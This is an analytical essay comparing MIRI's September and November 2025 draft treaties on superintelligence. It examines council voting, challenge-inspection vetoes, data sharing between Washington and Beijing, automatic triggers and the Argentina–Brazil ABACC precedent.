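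If Anyone Builds It published the first draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, in September 2025 alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft warns that its authors are not policymakers and don't know international law well. In November, Scher and colleagues published a version that reuses much of the wording but changes who is in charge.

### From fifteen votes to two

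The September draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency with three parts. A conference of all members, each with one vote, sets policy and the budget. An executive council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for members elected by region. A technical secretariat does the monitoring. The council decides by majority, so the permanent members would have guaranteed seats but no veto.

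The November draft replaces the conference and the 15-member council with an Executive Council made up of the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body sits beneath it. The council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries can join the agreement, and the council can admit new members. But MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, says the council would consist "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the two powers.

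| Question | September 2025 draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives tips? | The agency's secretariat | The technical body, which must share what it receives with Washington and Beijing |
| Who sees monitoring data? | The agency's staff, and all members if the agency finds a violation in a declared training run | The technical body, the United States and China |
| Who approves a challenge inspection? | A majority of the 15-member council | The United States and China together |
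| Who decides whether a member broke the treaty? | A majority of the council | The United States and China together |
| What do third states learn? | Evidence of violations in declared training runs, and whatever the council reports to the conference | What the two powers choose to share, and public statements justifying any sabotage or attack |

Both drafts require the host to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the call for an inspection, and no member has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. The accuser and the accused must both approve the inspectors. Neither draft's inspection article has a remedy for an accused government that approves nobody, whereas North Korea's agreement with the IAEA does.

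The September draft also needs a clearer voting rule. It requires approval from "a majority of the Executive Council", which probably means eight of the 15 members, because another rule in the draft instead specifies a majority of those "present and voting". Abstentions would then count against the accuser. The IAEA Board's 2011 vote to report Syria would have failed under such a rule, because the 17 members in favour were half of the 34 who voted or abstained.

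Alliances might matter too. If the United States accused China with the support of Britain and France, it would need votes from five of the ten elected members. If China accused the United States with Russia's support, it would need six. Chinese negotiators would probably notice this difference. Many elected members would prefer to abstain in either case.

### How an accused power could block its own inspection

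Suppose the United States has good evidence of a secret data centre in China. Under the November draft, it can ask the council for a challenge inspection, but China is one of the council's two members and can refuse. The United States can also raise a formal concern, which China must acknowledge within 36 hours and answer within five days. If the answer is unconvincing, the dispute goes to the same council, where China can block any finding or penalty against itself.

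Scher and colleagues base their inspection article on the Chemical Weapons Convention but leave out its most useful feature, the rule that the accused state has no vote on the inspection. They call challenge inspections a "critical function" because, without a credible threat of detection, each side may fear that the other will cheat. This seems right, and it is a good argument against letting the accused state veto an inspection.

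Excluding the accused from the vote would not fix this, because the council has only two members and the accuser would then decide alone. Each power could then demand up to 20 inspections a year anywhere in the other's territory. That might be workable, but the United States dropped a similar demand in the INF talks. Enlarging the council would not help either, because the consensus rule would give every new member a veto.

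The consensus rule also gives each country more power over the other's declared training than over its secret training. Under the November draft, any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the site. China alone could therefore stop an American company's declared run, but it could not enter a suspected secret site in the United States without American consent.

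The same approval rule applies to other members. A Brazilian university that wanted to use more than 10^22 operations, which 16 H100s can perform in about a week, would have to show its code and data and get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Brazil would have no say over American or Chinese runs. Under the September draft, the university would instead report to the agency and could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days.

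### Everything goes to both capitals

The technical body must give the United States and China all the information it receives or produces, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results, without filtering it.

This would be very useful to the less informed government. In the earlier example of unequal intelligence, routine inspections narrowed the gap, and here that government would also get the data behind the inspectors' conclusions, though it would need specialists to interpret it. The September draft would give it less information, because the agency would keep information about declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation, but this would better protect both powers' commercial and military secrets.

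The sharing rule is a mistake for tips. Read literally, it would require the technical body to pass an American tip about a Chinese data centre to Beijing. Washington would therefore submit only what it was willing to tell China directly, and the technical body would receive few of the most valuable tips.

Whistleblowers would have a similar problem. The technical body may reveal their identities only when strictly necessary, but it must also withhold nothing from either power. A Chinese engineer who wanted to report a secret training run could not tell from the draft which rule would prevail. Negotiators could solve both problems by exempting tips and sources' identities from the sharing rule.

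The shared data could also help either side plan an attack. Each country must submit a register of its chip clusters, including their locations and sizes, and update it at least every 90 days. Both drafts allow a member to sabotage or bomb AI facilities as a last resort, if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. They treat any unauthorised training that breaks their limits as an attempt to do so. Scher and colleagues write that gathering chips in known places would make them easier to disable if a country persisted in violating the agreement.

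If China blocked an inspection, the United States could impose sanctions, leave the agreement or attack the site, but it could not use the agreement to find out what was inside. A member does not need the council's approval before it attacks. The council would review the attack afterwards, but it acts by consensus, so the attacker could block a finding against itself. Under the September draft, the council would instead review the attack by majority vote and report to all the members.

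### Why the authors want a small council

Scher and colleagues justify their design by arguing that no agreement can work without the United States and China, which lead in AI, and that powerful countries will join only if it serves their security. They favor a small council because it can change the rules quickly. They also expect each power to insist on judging the other's compliance from its own analysis, so the draft supports the intelligence work that both already do instead of creating an intelligence service for the technical body. They think such a service would be unprecedented, and unnecessary since every government already has a strong reason to watch for superintelligence.

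The first reason is the strongest. A two-member council gives China the same vote as the United States, which partly provides the reciprocity that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants. But Cai also objects to a closed club of technological powers, and this council would be close to one.

The argument about speed is weaker, because a small council acts quickly only when its members agree. As training methods improve, the limit may have to come down. The head of the technical body can lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Approval takes a majority in the September draft, while in the November draft either power could let the change lapse. Scher and colleagues value consensus because it would stop governments from relaxing the limits under short-term pressure, but consensus would make the limits just as hard to tighten.

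MIRI also suggests that the council could act as a "neutral arbitrator". It might be neutral in a dispute between other countries, such as Indonesia and Brazil, but not in one between its own two members.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once. They describe one hypothetical path, which begins with a joint declaration and limited information-sharing. The two powers then set up secure communication channels, confidentially share their data-centre locations each year, and give notice of large training runs, with limits coming later. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 resembles the communication channels in the second stage, but they have not announced any exchange of data-centre locations or notice of training runs.

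### An alarm without an accuser

The veto matters less if an inspection can start without a vote, as it would under the automatic trigger that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose. Their worldwide monitoring network would look for signs of unusual AI work in four kinds of data:

- electricity use
- chip exports
- patterns in the use of cloud services
- readings that operators share voluntarily

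Inspectors would also make routine visits to the largest sites, and governments could still ask for inspections themselves.

False alarms would be a serious problem. If a country had 500 monitored data centres and each produced one reading a week, there would be 26,000 readings a year. If only 0.2% of innocent readings looked suspicious, there would be about 52 false alarms a year. Inspecting each one would use up an annual cap of 20 inspections, like MIRI's, by the middle of May. To stay within the cap, the network could wrongly flag no more than about one reading in 1,300, but making the alarm less sensitive would cause it to miss more real violations.

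Deciding what counts as strange would also be hard. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, and that AI changes on cycles of 6 to 24 months. A pattern that looked suspicious one year might be normal the next. They leave calibrating the triggers for later work, though this would determine how often inspectors responded to false alarms.

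The data would not be fully independent of governments either. A cheating government could falsify its electricity records, and the operator of a secret site would not volunteer readings. Another government could set off the alarm by reporting a suspicious chip shipment, without being identified as the accuser. This might help a government with a correct accusation protect its source, but a government could also use it to harass a rival.

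### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil have combined mutual inspection with an international inspectorate for more than 30 years. Their 1991 agreement to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes set up a joint agency, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Marzo (2004), in *Regional Arrangements*, described how it worked when he was one of its senior officers.

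The governments of Argentina and Brazil each appoint two of the four members of ABACC's governing commission. Each country's inspectors visit the other's sites. In 2004 each country supplied about 30 inspectors, who mostly worked for their own nuclear authorities and joined ABACC's inspections when called. The two governments split ABACC's annual budget of $3 million equally and paid their own inspectors separately. In 2003 ABACC carried out 108 inspections at the two countries' 76 nuclear facilities and other locations.

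If ABACC's staff find a discrepancy in a country's records, they must tell the commission immediately. The commission then tells that country, which must correct the problem. If a country breaks its commitments, the commission informs both governments. If the breach is serious, the other government can suspend or end the agreement after notifying the heads of the United Nations and the Organization of American States.

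So far this resembles the November draft, with two rivals sharing control of a technical body. But Argentina and Brazil also signed an agreement with ABACC and the IAEA that took effect in March 1994. It covers all nuclear material in both countries, as North Korea's agreement did in its case, and gives the IAEA its own right to inspect. ABACC passes both countries' accounting reports to the IAEA, and by 1997 it was doing this within about two working days.

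If the commission's four members split evenly, the IAEA could still investigate and report to its own Board, so other governments don't have to rely on what Argentina and Brazil say about each other. The November draft has no equivalent of the IAEA. It could be revised to keep the two-member council and add a separate inspectorate with its own access to data centres and its own right to publish findings.

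ABACC had carried out 3,000 inspections by 2018 and was still operating on 3 November 2026, when it hosted the 24th meeting of the committee that coordinates its work with the IAEA.

ABACC is a much less convincing precedent for hostile powers. Argentina and Brazil signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, and their presidents issued several joint declarations on nuclear policy before the two countries created ABACC. Neither country had nuclear weapons. ABACC attributes its success partly to continuous political commitment from both governments, which Washington and Beijing could not take for granted. It does not appear to have had to handle a serious accusation of cheating.

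Its staffing would be harder to copy, too. Marzo considers it an advantage that inspectors have run or regulated the kinds of plant they visit, with around 15 years of relevant experience on average. The equivalent in AI would be to send engineers from American companies into Chinese data centres and Chinese engineers into American ones. They would understand what they saw, but each side would worry about what the other's engineers learned.

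### Access to chips as a penalty

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would check whether countries regulate advanced AI properly. Under a separate agreement, only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. This would penalise violators without a Security Council vote.

The threat would work best against countries that depend on imported chips. China is trying to make its own, and success would weaken the threat. No outside supplier could put the same pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. Belfield's agency would also grow out of cooperation among the United States and its allies, and his proposal for a joint American-led AI project leaves agreements with adversaries until last. Beijing would have good reason to see the agency as an extension of American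 export controls.

China does not appear to have published a treaty draft as detailed as MIRI's. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization focused on cooperation and access to technology, but the proposal did not include an inspectorate to check a limit on training.

### One suspected building, three arrangements

A hypothetical case shows the differences. Satellite pictures show a guarded building with a new substation in a military area, and an intelligence service suspects that it contains an undeclared data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which could exceed MIRI's training limit in 28 hours. If the suspicion is wrong, the building is a factory for missile parts, which the AI agreement allows but the host wants to keep secret.

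As before, A is the government with better intelligence and B is its rival. The bilateral arrangement has a consultative commission and lets each side inspect only declared sites. The inspectorate follows the September draft.

| Suspicion | Bilateral | Inspectorate | November draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suspects B, correctly | A confronts B, which can deny it and keep A out | Inspectors enter if A wins eight votes | B can veto the inspection |
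| A suspects B, wrongly | B can explain, or invite A in and risk its secrets | Inspectors can clear B | B can agree to an inspection, or veto it and look guilty |
| B suspects A, correctly | B has little evidence and no right to enter | B may struggle to win eight votes, but the agency's chip records may help | A can veto the inspection, but B can study A's chip records |
| B suspects A, wrongly | B may never be sure | Inspectors can clear A | A can agree to an inspection, or veto it and leave B suspicious |

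Inspectors could settle the main question by going inside. Scher and colleagues observe that anyone who enters a large data centre can tell immediately what it is. At eight chips per server, 10,000 H100s would fill 1,250 servers. The host would have trouble removing these in 24 hours while foreign officials searched vehicles leaving the site, as both drafts allow. The host might erase the records of what the chips had been doing, but the undeclared chips would still be a violation. Inspectors would need little expertise in AI training to detect it.

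If A is right about B, the bilateral arrangement lets A confront B fastest and protects A's sources best. But B can deny the accusation, and A then has to decide whether to publish its evidence or suspend its own obligations. Under the September draft, A would have to show enough evidence to persuade eight governments, some of which might leak it. In return, A could get inspectors into the building and a finding that other countries would have more reason to believe.

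The inspectorate's advantage is larger when B is right about A. B may have only a blurred picture, which would not persuade many council members. But the agency would track new chips from the factory to a declared data centre, and if 10,000 had disappeared on the way, B's accusation would be much stronger. Under the November draft, B could find the same gap because the technical body would give it the records. A could still keep inspectors out, but B would know more than under a bilateral arrangement that did not track chips.

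The inspectorate does best when a suspicion is false. Its staff could look for servers, report that there were none and say nothing about the missile parts. The host would probably trust them more than its rival's officers, though the memory of American spies in Iraq might make it wary. In a bilateral dispute, A could at least keep watching the building, as the United States did with the unfamiliar Soviet silos. B's satellites might not be good enough for that, so B could leave an agreement that A had kept.

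Under the November draft, much depends on how often innocent governments veto inspections. Suppose the accuser thinks there is a 40% chance that the site is a data centre. A guilty host would veto an inspection 95% of the time and an innocent one 30% of the time. After a veto, the accuser's estimate should rise to

(0.4 × 0.95) ÷ [(0.4 × 0.95) + (0.6 × 0.3)] ≈ 68%.

If the host agrees to the inspection, the estimate falls to about 5% before anyone enters. But if innocent hosts veto 90% of requests because they routinely protect military sites, a veto leaves the estimate at 41%, almost where it started. (These probabilities are invented.) A veto would therefore be useful evidence only if the two powers usually accepted inspections.

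A third state might not hear about the veto, because the November draft does not require the council to announce that a member has blocked an inspection. Publishing every refusal would take little effort and reveal no military secrets beyond the site's location.

Negotiators could also borrow the automatic trigger, but only for missing chips. If the chip records showed that a large number had gone missing, an inspection of a suspected site would go ahead unless both powers voted to stop it. Counting missing chips would probably cause fewer false alarms than searching for unusual computing patterns, and the accused country could no longer block the inspection alone. The trigger would not cover chips that had never entered the records, including those smuggled before the agreement began.
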